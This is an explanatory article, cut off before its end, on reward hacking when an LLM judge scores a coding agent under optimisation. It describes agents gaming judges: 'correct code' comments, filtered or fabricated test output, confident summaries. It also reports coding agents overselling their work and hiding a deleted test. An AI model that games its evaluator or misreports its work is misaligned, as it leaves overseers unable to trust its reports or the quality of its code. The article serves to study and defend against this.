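# Reward hacking when an LLM judge's score is the fitness function for optimising an agent

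## How an LLM judge's score is used to optimise an agent

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model (LLM) take actions such as opening files, running commands and editing code. Developers improve agents by trying changes and keeping those that raise a score. For much of what agents do, that score now comes from another LLM, the judge, which reads the agent's work and grades it. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises because the agent's output exploits the judge's mistakes, while the work gets no better.

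A developer can use an LLM judge's scores to choose between two versions of an agent that fixes bugs. In one such bug, a function that reads dates from customer records crashes on 29 February. The agent receives the bug report and a copy of the code, then submits a diff (the list of lines it added and removed), the printed output of the tests it ran, and a short summary of the fix. The judge reads all three and returns a score from 0 to 10, and nobody has to run the function on a new set of dates. The developer runs both versions on a few hundred similar bugs, keeps the one with the higher average score and deletes the other.

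### What a judge is and why developers use one

A judge is usually a general-purpose model with grading instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which instructs the judge to analyse the output step by step and then give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A judge can also compare two outputs and name the better one, or grade an output against a reference answer. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), people began using LLM judges because human grading does not scale and older automatic metrics do not capture meaning well.

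Many developers replace the single overall grade with a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, built one for bug fixing. An agent explores the code and writes the criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A judge then marks each criterion as met (1) or unmet (0), and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

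S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A rubric for the date bug might give "accepts 29 February in leap years" a weight of 3, "edits only the date module" a weight of 2 and "explains the change in a comment" a weight of 1. A patch that handles leap years and explains the change in a comment, but also edits other modules, scores 4/6, or 0.67. A rubric narrows what the judge has to decide at each step, but it also introduces new kinds of failure.

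Developers can run tests instead of using an LLM judge, and they do where good tests exist. But each task needs its own working environment, which is costly at scale. Raghavendra and colleagues add that the results can be sparse or brittle, and a pass or a fail often does little to distinguish one candidate from another. Tests also cover only part of what a developer wants. A patch can pass every test and still miss the root cause or rewrite much more code than necessary.

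Other tasks have no automatic check at all. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that rule-based checkers typically need a known answer, which many domains cannot supply. *Agent-GWO* (2026), a method for optimising prompts, ranks candidates by exact-match accuracy when a correct answer exists, using the judge only to break ties, and otherwise uses a weighted sum of the judge's scores. The Chinese company DeepSeek similarly trained the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) using fixed rules for mathematics and programming problems, and reward models (networks trained to output a score) for general requests. Ordinary software work falls between these cases, since a change to a large codebase usually has tests for only some of its effects.

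### From a score to a changed agent

Researchers call the judge's score the reward in reinforcement learning, a verifier score in output selection, and fitness in evolutionary search. The optimiser is whatever changes the agent to raise this score. It can update the model's weights, select among its outputs, or edit the text and code around the model.

**Training the weights.** A model's weights are the numerical parameters that determine how likely it is to produce any given text. A common way to adjust them is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt receives a score. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines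 the direction and size of the update. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the judge gives four attempts at the date bug scores of 4, 6, 6 and 8. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. If the judge scored all four attempts two points too high, the advantages would stay the same, because the mean would also rise by two points. An error that favours one attempt over the others does change them, and dividing by the standard deviation can magnify very small differences. For example, scores of 7.9, 8, 8 and 8.1 produce the same four advantages.

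GRPO also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the reference copy's and is zero when the two are identical. To compute it, one samples outputs from the trained model, divides each output's probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference copy, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The penalty's weight was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, which also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. With these replacements, the penalty slows the drift but does not keep the model close to its starting point.

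An LLM judge can supply the score in this procedure. In *AgentEvolver* (2025), a system for agents that train on tasks they generate, a judge reads the full record of an agent's actions and compares it with a reference solution. The judge scores correct attempts in a high range and incorrect ones in a low range, and deducts points for wasted steps.

Best-of-n selection uses the judge's scores to choose among an agent's outputs and leaves the agent's weights unchanged. The agent makes n attempts, the judge scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring attempt. Raghavendra and colleagues draw 16 patches per bug and keep the one that scores best on the rubric. Selection can make a rare kind of output common. If one attempt in twenty has a feature that always earns the top score, at least one of sixteen independent attempts will have it about 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). This probability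 is the same whether the feature is an unusually careful fix or an unusually persuasive summary. Developers may also train the model on the winning attempts, a use of scores that Liu and colleagues treat under data curation. Training then carries the effect of selection into the weights.

An agent's behaviour depends on its written instructions and on the program that calls the model, handles its tools and responds to failures. Both are text, so another language model can rewrite them. Prompt optimisation changes only the instructions. *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) outlines its history. An early method, APE, had a model propose instructions and kept the highest-scoring ones. OPRO showed the model earlier prompts with their scores and asked for a better one. *GEPA* (2025) has a model study records of the agent's attempts, diagnose problems in words and test revised prompts.

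These methods closely resemble evolution. In *Promptbreeder* (2023), the program draws two prompts from a population, measures the fitness of each, and replaces the less fit prompt with a mutated copy of the fitter one. Later systems apply the idea to whole programs. The coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) modifies its own code repository, and the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes successors, including one that revises its own tools while it works on a task.

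Much of this work measured fitness with something a computer could check, such as the answers to a set of questions. In *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an LLM judge "completely replaces the traditional fitness function". One model splits a request into yes-or-no requirements, the judge marks each candidate against them, and the candidate's fitness is the share it meets. The fitter half of the population become parents, and a model revises them using the judge's written comments.

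Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, use a judge to rewrite an agent's program, and each round runs as follows:

1. A model reads the current best program, records of recent attempts, and the judge's scores and comments on them.
2. It writes several candidate programs.
3. Each candidate runs on every task, and the judge scores each run.
4. The candidate with the highest mean score replaces the current program, but only if its mean is higher than the current program's.

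Unlike GRPO, which receives only numbers, an optimiser that reads the judge's comments gets a written description of the faults the judge identified, including any it identified mistakenly.

### True quality and the judge's score

Teng and colleagues use separate functions for the true reward for what the agent did on a task and the judge's estimate of that reward from the observable record. The search uses only the estimate, and the researchers check the true reward afterwards as an audit.

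The same separation applies to the date bug. True quality is whether the repaired function handles dates correctly, and the judge's score is the number it returns after reading the diff, the test output and the summary. Suppose one version of the agent corrects the leap-year rule and describes the fix in six words, and the judge gives it 7. Another version intercepts the crash, silently records 28 February, and submits a passing test with a thorough account of the root cause, and the judge gives it 8. If the versions compare like this on most bugs, the developer keeps the worse one. A judge can be accurate on average and still cause this, because the optimiser acts on the ordering of candidates. Teng and colleagues likewise say that what matters for their own judge is agreement with the true reward near the decisions about which program to keep.

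Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is the part of a judge's error that varies when the same judge grades the same output again. Repetition reduces it, which is why *Agent-GWO* averages three runs. Bias is the part that stays the same each time. If the judge reliably adds a point for a confident summary, averaging a hundred gradings won't remove that point, and an optimiser can learn to gain it. Treating the score as true quality plus bias plus noise is a simplification, since a real judge's errors may well depend on how good the code is, but it separates the errors that averaging can reduce from those it can't.

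Researchers can rarely observe true quality in full, so they estimate it with tests the agent never saw, human review, or a stronger judge used only for measurement. A claim that true quality fell is therefore a claim that one of these estimates fell.

### Goodhart's law and the definition of reward hacking

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once they optimise for the measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually attributed to his 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Developers typically trust a judge because, on a sample of ordinary outputs, its scores agreed with human graders or with tests, but optimisation moves the agent towards outputs that were rare in that sample.

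Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They consider a set of policies, where a policy is a complete way of behaving, such as one version of an agent. A proxy score S and a true objective Q are hackable on that set if it contains two policies π and π′ with

S(π) < S(π′) and Q(π) > Q(π′).

A proxy is hackable if it ranks one policy above another and the true objective ranks them the opposite way. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, but the owner prefers the reverse. On the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy that is not constant is unhackable only if it orders the policies exactly as the true objective does. No practical judge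 meets that standard. But hackability means only that hacking could happen. The paper calls it "far from a guarantee of hacking", since the optimiser may never come across such a pair of policies.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider that test too restrictive and instead define reward hacking relative to the ordinary behaviour of some base policy. They define a proxy as a score that correlates with the true objective on that behaviour, and say reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves true quality below the base policy's level. Requiring a correlation excludes scores that were never related to the goal. Wang and colleagues set a lower bar, counting it as hacking when the bias term rises during training while true quality stays flat or falls.

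The last of these definitions suits LLM judges best, because it covers an agent that learns to write better summaries for the same broken patches, even if no patch got worse. Reward hacking is raising the score by exploiting errors in the score while true quality stays the same or falls. Overoptimisation is the narrower case in which true quality has begun to fall while the score is still rising. This definition of reward hacking excludes an agent whose code and summaries both improve, even though part of its gain in score is spurious.

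### What reward hacking is not

Every LLM judge makes errors, such as passing a broken patch. These errors become reward hacking when optimisation makes such patches more frequent because the judge overrates them. This can happen through selection on the score alone, even if the agent has no intention to deceive. The relevant evidence is a change in how often such patches appear before and after optimisation, since a single bad verdict shows very little.

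Tampering means interfering with the machinery that produces or stores the score, such as by editing the results file or replacing the judge's instructions. The boundary between tampering and other reward hacking is partly a convention. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the usual distinction "somewhat imprecise". With a judge, a workable rule is that an agent tampers when it influences the score other than through its submission, for example by overwriting a score of 4 with a 9. Weakening a test so that the printed output shows a pass only alters the evidence in the submission, and a careful judge could still detect it because the altered test appears in the diff.

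Finding the answer key is a separate problem from hacking the score. Raghavendra and colleagues blocked access to the hidden tests, the reference patches and the project's version history, which might contain the official fix. An agent that copied that fix would submit correct code, so a high score would be accurate, but it would not show that the agent can fix bugs. The two problems overlap when an agent reads the hidden tests and writes an incorrect program that returns only the values needed to pass them. If the judge rewards that program, the agent has also hacked the score.

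## What the judge reads about code, and what it cannot see

A judge that does not run the code has to infer from text whether it works, and the agent writes or arranges most of that text. The judge can be shown five kinds of evidence about a patch: the diff, its comments and names, test output, the agent's reasoning as it worked, and its final summary. Some judges read all five. Raghavendra and colleagues give their judge only the task, the rubric and the patch, because earlier work had found that an agent's reasoning can unduly influence a verifier.

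| Channel | Who produces it | Can the agent alter it without altering what the code does? | What a judge could check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | Version-control software, from the agent's edits | Partly, by rearranging or padding the code | The task and the rest of the codebase |
| Comments and names | The agent | Yes | The code beside them |
| Test output | A test program, on a command the agent chose | Yes, by choosing, filtering or rewriting the tests | The command, the source of the tests, a fresh run |
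| Reasoning | The agent | Yes | The actions and results recorded beside it |
| Final summary | The agent | Yes | All the other channels |

### The five channels in practice

The diff is the hardest of these to misrepresent, because it is the work itself. Raghavendra and colleagues' rubrics score it on four things: whether the edits are small and local, whether they meet the stated requirements, whether they leave the tests and the wider codebase intact, and whether the code looks as if it would run properly. Patches that failed the hidden tests tended to lose points on all of these except leaving the tests and codebase intact. Most failed because of ordinary mistakes, not cheating.

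A diff shows the lines that changed, though, and whether they work depends on unchanged code too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed 339 claims from real coding sessions that an agent had withdrawn or corrected after the user challenged them. In one session the agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every result. But the page's own search requests still set a limit of 100, so the new default never applied. A judge with only the diff could not have known this. The date fix could fail in the same way if the agent corrected the leap-year function but the program that imports customer records used an older copy of it.

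Comments and names appear in the diff but have no effect on what the program computes. An agent can write "handles leap years" above any code. To check that comment, the judge must work out what the code below it does, just as it would if the comment weren't there.

An agent can shape test output, which looks more objective because a program prints it. The agent chooses which command to run and how much of the result to keep, and it often writes the tests as well. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran Biome, a tool that looks for formatting and other errors, and filtered the output down to a line stating that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent then reported "All clean". Biome can print that line even when it has found problems, and a later run did find one. In another session, a rebuilt plugin passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured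 the user that it would start without hanging. The test had used a mock client, a stand-in for the real service, and the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. Both outputs were real, but a judge would need the command and the source of the test to see how little they covered.

A judge can compare an agent's reasoning with its actions step by step, but it may not do so. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this with agents that use websites rather than write code. The researchers rewrote the reasoning in 800 recorded runs and left every action and screenshot unchanged. The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that a judge accepts as successes. Reasoning that described invented progress raised this rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for two of the nine judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. A more confident tone, with no new claims, typically raised it by 5 to 10 points.

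The agent has the most freedom in its final summary. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) uses the term "message-code inconsistency" for descriptions that do not match the change they accompany. A judge with the full record can catch many of these mismatches, but how many depends on its method. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a set of work reports and the records behind them, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of the claims the researchers had marked as unfaithful, and was right about 79% of the claims it flagged. When they had the same model extract each claim and compare it with the record, guided by a list of common discrepancies, it caught 87% and was right about 91% of the claims it flagged.

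The judge often does not see the full record. Developers shorten it to save space, or a helper agent does part of the work and passes back only a result. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, had seven models judge the same runs of tool-using agents with complete and with reduced records. About 31% of the verdicts that were correct on the complete record became wrong or unusable when the record showed several operations as one or hid a helper's steps, and 20% did when it left out earlier history. Restoring the missing steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. The runs had not changed, so the reduced records caused these failures.

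### How informative a piece of evidence is

Evidence helps a judge to the extent that it accompanies correct code more often than wrong code. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | correct code) / P(evidence | wrong code)

Multiplying the prior odds that a patch is correct by this ratio gives the odds after the judge has seen the evidence. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

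Suppose an agent produces 100 correct patches and 100 wrong ones. It writes a clean summary, one that reports no remaining problems, for 80 of the correct patches and 20 of the wrong ones. A patch with a clean summary is therefore 80% likely to be correct, and the likelihood ratio is 4 (80% / 20%).

Now suppose the agent changes so that it writes clean summaries for 95% of its correct patches and 90% of its wrong ones. Of the 185 patches with clean summaries, 95 are correct, or only about 51%. The ratio has fallen to 1.06. The code is no better or worse, since 100 of the 200 patches work in both cases. But a judge that still treats a clean summary as it did before now overrates 90 wrong patches instead of 20.

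The likelihood ratio therefore depends on the agent and its habits as well as the words, so the same sentence can be good evidence from one version of an agent and nearly worthless from the next. If optimisation caused the change, this is Goodhart's law applied to a single piece of evidence.

Agreement between channels is weaker evidence when they share errors. Suppose clean test output also had a likelihood ratio of 4. If its errors were independent of the summary's, the two together would raise even odds of correctness to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the agent wrote its summary by paraphrasing the test output, the summary would add nothing and the probability would stay at 80%. The same agent usually writes the comments, reasoning and summary, and often repeats its mistakes across them, so a judge that counts them as three separate confirmations will be too confident.

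### What a trained verifier relied on

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much different sources of information contributed to a verifier's choices. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs and ran it 26 times on each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the problems. At least one of the 26 attempts was right for 64.4% of them, which is the score a perfect selector would have reached.

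Their selector was a 14-billion-parameter model that read the task, the final patch and the trajectory, which is the full sequence of the agent's thoughts, actions and results. It had learned from 5,700 trajectories, half of them successful, to predict the word YES for a correct attempt and NO for an incorrect one. Its score was

s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

This LLM judge learned to grade from labelled examples instead of grading instructions. The attempts it chose solved 42.8% of the problems. The researchers then trained versions that read less. The attempts chosen by a version that read only the patch solved 37.6%. Those chosen by another version, which appears to have read the trajectory without the agent's thoughts, solved 41.4%.

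Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies heavily on features such as the agent's thoughts, although the patch alone determines whether the bug is fixed. Their results support a narrower conclusion. Removing the whole trajectory lowered the success rate by 5.2 points, while removing only the thoughts lowered it by 1.4, or about seven problems out of 500, so most of the benefit probably came from the recorded actions and results. The verifier chose better with the trajectory than without it, so the trajectory was informative about these attempts. But they came from an agent that had learned to fix bugs by imitating another model's successful attempts and had not been trained to raise this verifier's score. The experiment also doesn't show how well a verifier would do with the agent's narrative alone, since none of the three versions clearly removed only the patch.

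The researchers also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to a model's next word. They slid a window along the trajectory to find the passages with the highest average weight when the verifier answered. In one case, the verifier answered YES to a failed attempt to fix a bug in SymPy, a Python algebra library. The top two passages were a list that began "Successfully reproduced the issue" and a remark that began "Great! The fix works". Attention weights are weak evidence of what caused an answer, because a passage can receive a high weight without changing the answer.

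Choosing patches by running tests worked about as well as choosing them by reading. A second model wrote tests for each problem. Discarding the patches that did worse on the project's existing tests, then choosing the one that passed the most new tests, solved 43.7% of the problems. Tests had different weaknesses from reading. For most problems, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests separated the best correct patch from the best wrong one, which left many patches tied. On a few problems, up to a tenth of the tests passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one.

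Jain and colleagues then combined the two methods. They discarded the patches that the verifier ranked low, ordered the rest by the number of tests passed, and used the verifier's score to break ties. This solved 51.0% of the problems, about seven points more than either method alone. The likelihood ratio explains why combining them could help so much. A persuasive narrative can mislead the verifier, and a test can be badly written, but neither problem causes the other, so the two methods tend to fail on different patches.

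These scores are out of date as measures of what agents can do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already reached 62.3% with tools when *R2E-Gym* appeared, and later agents have scored much higher. The comparison between verifiers is still useful because they all selected from the same attempts.

### Changing the text while the code stays the same

*R2E-Gym* varied what the verifier could read. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of presentation by changing how programs looked without changing what they computed. The researchers collected 200 contest problems for each of five programming languages, each with one correct and one incorrect solution by human programmers. They removed all comments from the solutions, then asked six models whether each solution was correct, before and after the changes.

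The simplest change was to insert the comment "correct code" at the top. The results for Python were as follows.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 36.9% → 49.0% | 2.3 → 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 88.1% | 36.5% → 48.2% | 2.2 → 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 19.3% → 34.7% | 3.3 → 2.4 |
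| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 16.5% → 41.9% | 3.0 → 2.0 |

The comment made all four judges more likely to accept code whether or not it worked, and their acceptance became a less reliable sign of correct code. Llama had been too strict, and the comment partly corrected this, so its overall accuracy on Python rose slightly. An optimiser would still gain from adding the comment, because it raised the chance of acceptance even when the code was broken.

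Other changes had mixed effects. Replacing variable names with random 24-letter strings raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong Python solutions by 11.7 points, although it would make the code harder for a person to follow. Adding one unused function at the top of the program had no consistent effect across the judges, but adding eight raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong solutions from 36.5% to 53.4%. Comments implying that an expert had written the code had little effect. Comments describing the wrong task made judges harsher, and GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java solutions fell from 86.5% to 59.8%.

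Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini to write test cases before giving a verdict. This reduced the effect of the "correct code" comment on wrong solutions from 11.7 points to 6.7, but average accuracy on the unaltered solutions fell from 71.6% to 66.75%. The judges are now old, and the programs were short. The researchers also planted the cues themselves, whereas an agent under optimisation would have to come across them.

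Newer work suggests that later models have the same problem. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked judges to choose between good and bad code and varied only the wording of the prompt, for instance by presenting one option as a refined version. Accuracy rose when the wording favoured the correct option and fell, often by a lot, when it favoured the other. When a GPT-based judge compared generated tests, adding a distraction to the prompt lowered its accuracy from 77.46% to 62.51%. An agent can't normally edit the judge's instructions, so these figures measure how fragile a judge is, not how much an agent could gain. But the agent's summary goes into the same prompt, and the agent can describe its own patch there as the refined version.

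### What agents report in real sessions

Tests with planted cues show that judges respond to misleading text, but they don't show how often agents produce it. To measure that, Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of about 6,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, and compared each report with the record of its session. Of these reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the record contradicted or did not support. 100 reports contained two or more.

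Few of these claims need to involve made-up work. Of the 339 claims that agents had withdrawn, 69.3% overstated what the work achieved, sometimes when the edits were real and the checks passed. One agent really did merge its changes, pass 225 tests and push the result before reporting "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository and the developer's pull request was unchanged.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a much stricter threshold. Zhang, who works at the AI research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 sessions from *SWE-chat* and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. A language model marked each session against a rubric for overselling, which covers declaring unfinished work done, overstating certainty and concealing errors. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences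 such as sending unreviewed code into production. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the *SWE-chat* sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own.

The 37% and 1.8% figures differ mostly because the studies counted different things. Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim in a report, even a wrong tally of to-do items, while Zhang counted sessions with flagrant or damaging cases. The gap between 1.8% and 0.1% is harder to explain, because the two groups of sessions differed in their users, tasks and models. The type of task probably matters. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the post that inspired Zhang's categories, describes frequent overselling. It adds that its author often gives agents very hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, which likely makes the problem more common and more visible.

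None of these figures shows that training against an LLM judge caused the overselling. Zhang observed agents in use and did not compare a model before and after such training. An agent could also pick up confident closing messages from examples written by people, or from training that rewarded finished tasks regardless of how the agent described them. The session studies do establish that misleading summaries are already common enough for an optimiser to select them if the judge scores them well.

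### Where presentation becomes deception

Two questions help to sort the doubtful cases. The first is whether the text would mislead a reader who trusts it about the code or the checks. If so, it is deceptive in effect, whatever produced it. The second is whether the text makes it easier or harder to tell correct code from wrong code. The answers can differ, and reward hacking depends more on the second.

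An agent can learn to reward hack without saying anything false, by changing the order of its summary. For example, it might write that it has corrected the leap-year rule and that all the date tests pass, then add in its last sentence that two-digit years still fail. This order is a matter of presentation, since it misleads nobody who reads to the end. But if the judge gives the same sentences a lower score when the failure comes first, optimisation can teach the agent to put good news first.

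A comment that describes a missing check is false, even if the agent meant to write the check and forgot. If the comment "rejects impossible dates" sits above a line that accepts any date, the judge can catch the error by reading that line. Other false claims are harder to catch. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection reported that a function filtered out certain sessions before displaying the rest. The agent had written the filter, and its tests passed, but under one condition an earlier line ended a search before the search had gathered the data the filter needed. A judge that looked for the filter would have found it and might well have stopped there.

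In a real case described by Zhang, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent deleted a failing test and noted this in its reasoning, but its summary didn't mention the deletion. The summary, headed "Integration Tests Converted", listed 16 conversions in the same file. Even if every line of that list was accurate, a reader would believe that every test had survived, so the omission is deceptive in effect. A judge could find the deletion if it was given either the diff or the agent's reasoning. Withholding the reasoning, as Raghavendra and colleagues do, protects a judge from being persuaded by it, but would also have hidden the agent's admission in this case.

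Test output from a script that the agent wrote can be either genuine evidence or a fabrication. In the failed SymPy attempt from *R2E-Gym*, the agent's own script printed "SUCCESS" for two examples, and this output was among the passages the verifier attended to most. If such a script runs the repaired code, its output is genuine but weak evidence, because the agent chose the examples and decided what counts as success. If the script prints "SUCCESS" whatever happens, the output is fabricated. The printed text is the same in both cases, so a judge can tell them apart only by reading the script's source.

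A refactor, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour, may only make a patch easier to review. Suppose the agent splits a tangled date function into three short ones with clear names, and the judge's score rises. If the designers value readable code, true quality has risen too. If they care only about correctness, the refactor can still be legitimate, because clear code makes it easier to see whether the leap-year rule is right. Such a refactor should raise the scores of correct patches and lower those of broken ones. Moon and colleagues' eight unused functions instead raised Gemini's acceptance of both correct solutions, by about 10 points, and wrong ones, by about 17.

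## Why effort moves from correct code to convincing evidence

An agent can raise a judge's score by fixing more of the bug or by presenting the fix better. The argument that optimisation shifts the agent towards presentation has four premises:

1. The score depends on the evidence the judge reads.
2. The agent can improve part of that evidence without improving the code.
3. Past some point, a further gain in score costs less through better evidence than through better code.
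4. The optimiser keeps whatever scores higher.

If all four conditions hold, effort moves from the code to the evidence. Any judge that gives weight to an agent's own summary meets the first two. The third depends on relative difficulty, so it can hold for one bug and fail for another, and most of the serious objections concern it. The fourth comes close to defining an optimiser, but an optimiser can keep only what the agent has tried.

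### What effort means for a language model

Economists who make this argument about people usually measure effort in hours of work. The nearest equivalents for an agent are the steps it takes and the tokens (words or parts of words) it writes. If a developer allows 40 steps per bug and the agent uses 10 of them on tests that are bound to pass, it has 30 left to look for the cause. Summaries take hardly any effort away from the code, since a polished one might take 300 tokens in a run of 50,000. An agent could therefore write better summaries and still investigate just as thoroughly.

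In training, effort also means how likely the model is to behave in each way. Suppose GRPO samples four attempts at the date bug, and the judge scores them as follows.

| Attempt | Judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fix, plain summary | 7 | −0.17 |
| Correct fix, polished summary | 9 | +1.18 |
| Broken fix, plain summary | 5 | −1.52 |
| Broken fix, polished summary | 8 | +0.51 |

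The advantages of the two correct fixes add up to +1.01, and those of the two fixes with polished summaries add up to +1.69. As a rough guide, the update makes both correct code and polished summaries more likely, but has a larger effect on polished summaries. It also makes the broken fix with a polished summary more likely and the correct fix with a plain summary less likely.

If the bug is so hard that all four attempts fail, only their summaries differ. Scores of 5, 5, 8 and 8 then give advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. The whole update reinforces polished summaries, because none of the attempts contained a correct fix. This would help to explain why there was so much overselling on very hard tasks in Redwood Research's post, although the post did not trace the behaviour to its cause.

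This calculation doesn't involve what the agent believed or wanted, but formal models often describe the agent as if it chose its report. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) assumes an agent that maximises its payment, and shows that if nobody verifies the outcome, any positive bonus for success makes it optimal to report success whatever happened. Selection on scores can produce the same pattern in a model that never chooses what to report.

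### Ten units of effort

In a small example that combines the four premises, an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between code (c) and presentation (p). True quality is √c, and the judge's score is √c + √p. The square roots give diminishing returns, so the first unit of effort spent on code adds more than the tenth.

| Code | Presentation | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
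| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.83 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 | 2.65 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.45 | 2.00 |

Suppose the agent starts with 9 units of effort on code and 1 on presentation. Extra effort on code would raise the score at a rate of 1/(2√9), or 0.17 per unit, and extra effort on presentation would raise it at 1/(2√1), or 0.5 per unit. Moving a little effort from code to presentation therefore adds about three times as much to the score as it takes away. The net gain shrinks as more effort moves and reaches zero when the two rates are equal, at 5 units each. At that point the score has risen from 4.00 to 4.47, and true quality has fallen from 3.00 to 2.24.

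The trade-off between score and true quality gets worse for the designers with each unit of effort moved from correct code to convincing evidence. The first unit adds 0.24 to the score and lowers true quality by 0.17, while the last adds only 0.02 and lowers true quality by 0.21. An optimiser that stopped halfway would get most of the gain in score and do much less damage.

This judge gives correct code full credit, and between two patches with equal presentation it always scores the better one higher. The loss comes entirely from the points it adds for presentation. If the score were √c + b√p, the agent's best split would be p/c = b². The agent would then put 8 of its 10 units into code when b = ½, and 9 when b = ⅓. Reducing the weight a judge gives to presentation therefore helps a good deal, even if some remains.

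If the budget doubles to 20 units, the score is highest with 10 units on code and 10 on presentation, which gives a true quality of 3.16. That is higher than both the 2.24 at the old optimum and the 3.00 the agent reached with 10 units before any optimisation. Putting all 20 units into code would have given 4.47. At any budget, true quality at the score's optimum is about 71% of what the agent could have achieved. This model therefore predicts misallocation, but it predicts a decline in true quality only when effort shifts to presentation faster than the budget grows. Training can make an agent more capable while also shifting its effort to presentation, so a developer who saw true quality rise could miss the wasted effort.

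### The economics of agents with several tasks

Economists have studied this problem using principal-agent models, in which one party (the principal) sets the rewards and another (the agent) decides how to work. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved that when some of an agent's tasks are easier to measure than others, rewarding what the principal can measure draws effort away from the rest. For example, a school that pays teachers by test results may get more test practice and less teaching of whatever the test leaves out.

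How the tasks interact also matters. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) summarises how economists distinguish two cases. Tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. Code and presentation can be either. An agent that has found the real cause of the date bug can explain it easily, but an agent that spends its last ten steps on a display of passing tests has none left for debugging.

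Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to AI agents. Their main proposition rests on four axioms:

- Quality has several dimensions, N in all.
- The evaluation covers only K of them, with K smaller than N.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited budget of effort.

Each dimension i has a true weight wᵢ, which is its value to the designers, and effort on it brings diminishing returns. The K dimensions that the evaluation covers also have a reward weight rᵢ. Wang and Huang then assume that the agent behaves as if it were maximising quality under a third set, the effective weights:

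effective weight = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers dimension i

effective weight = (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by any concern for quality it has already learned. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

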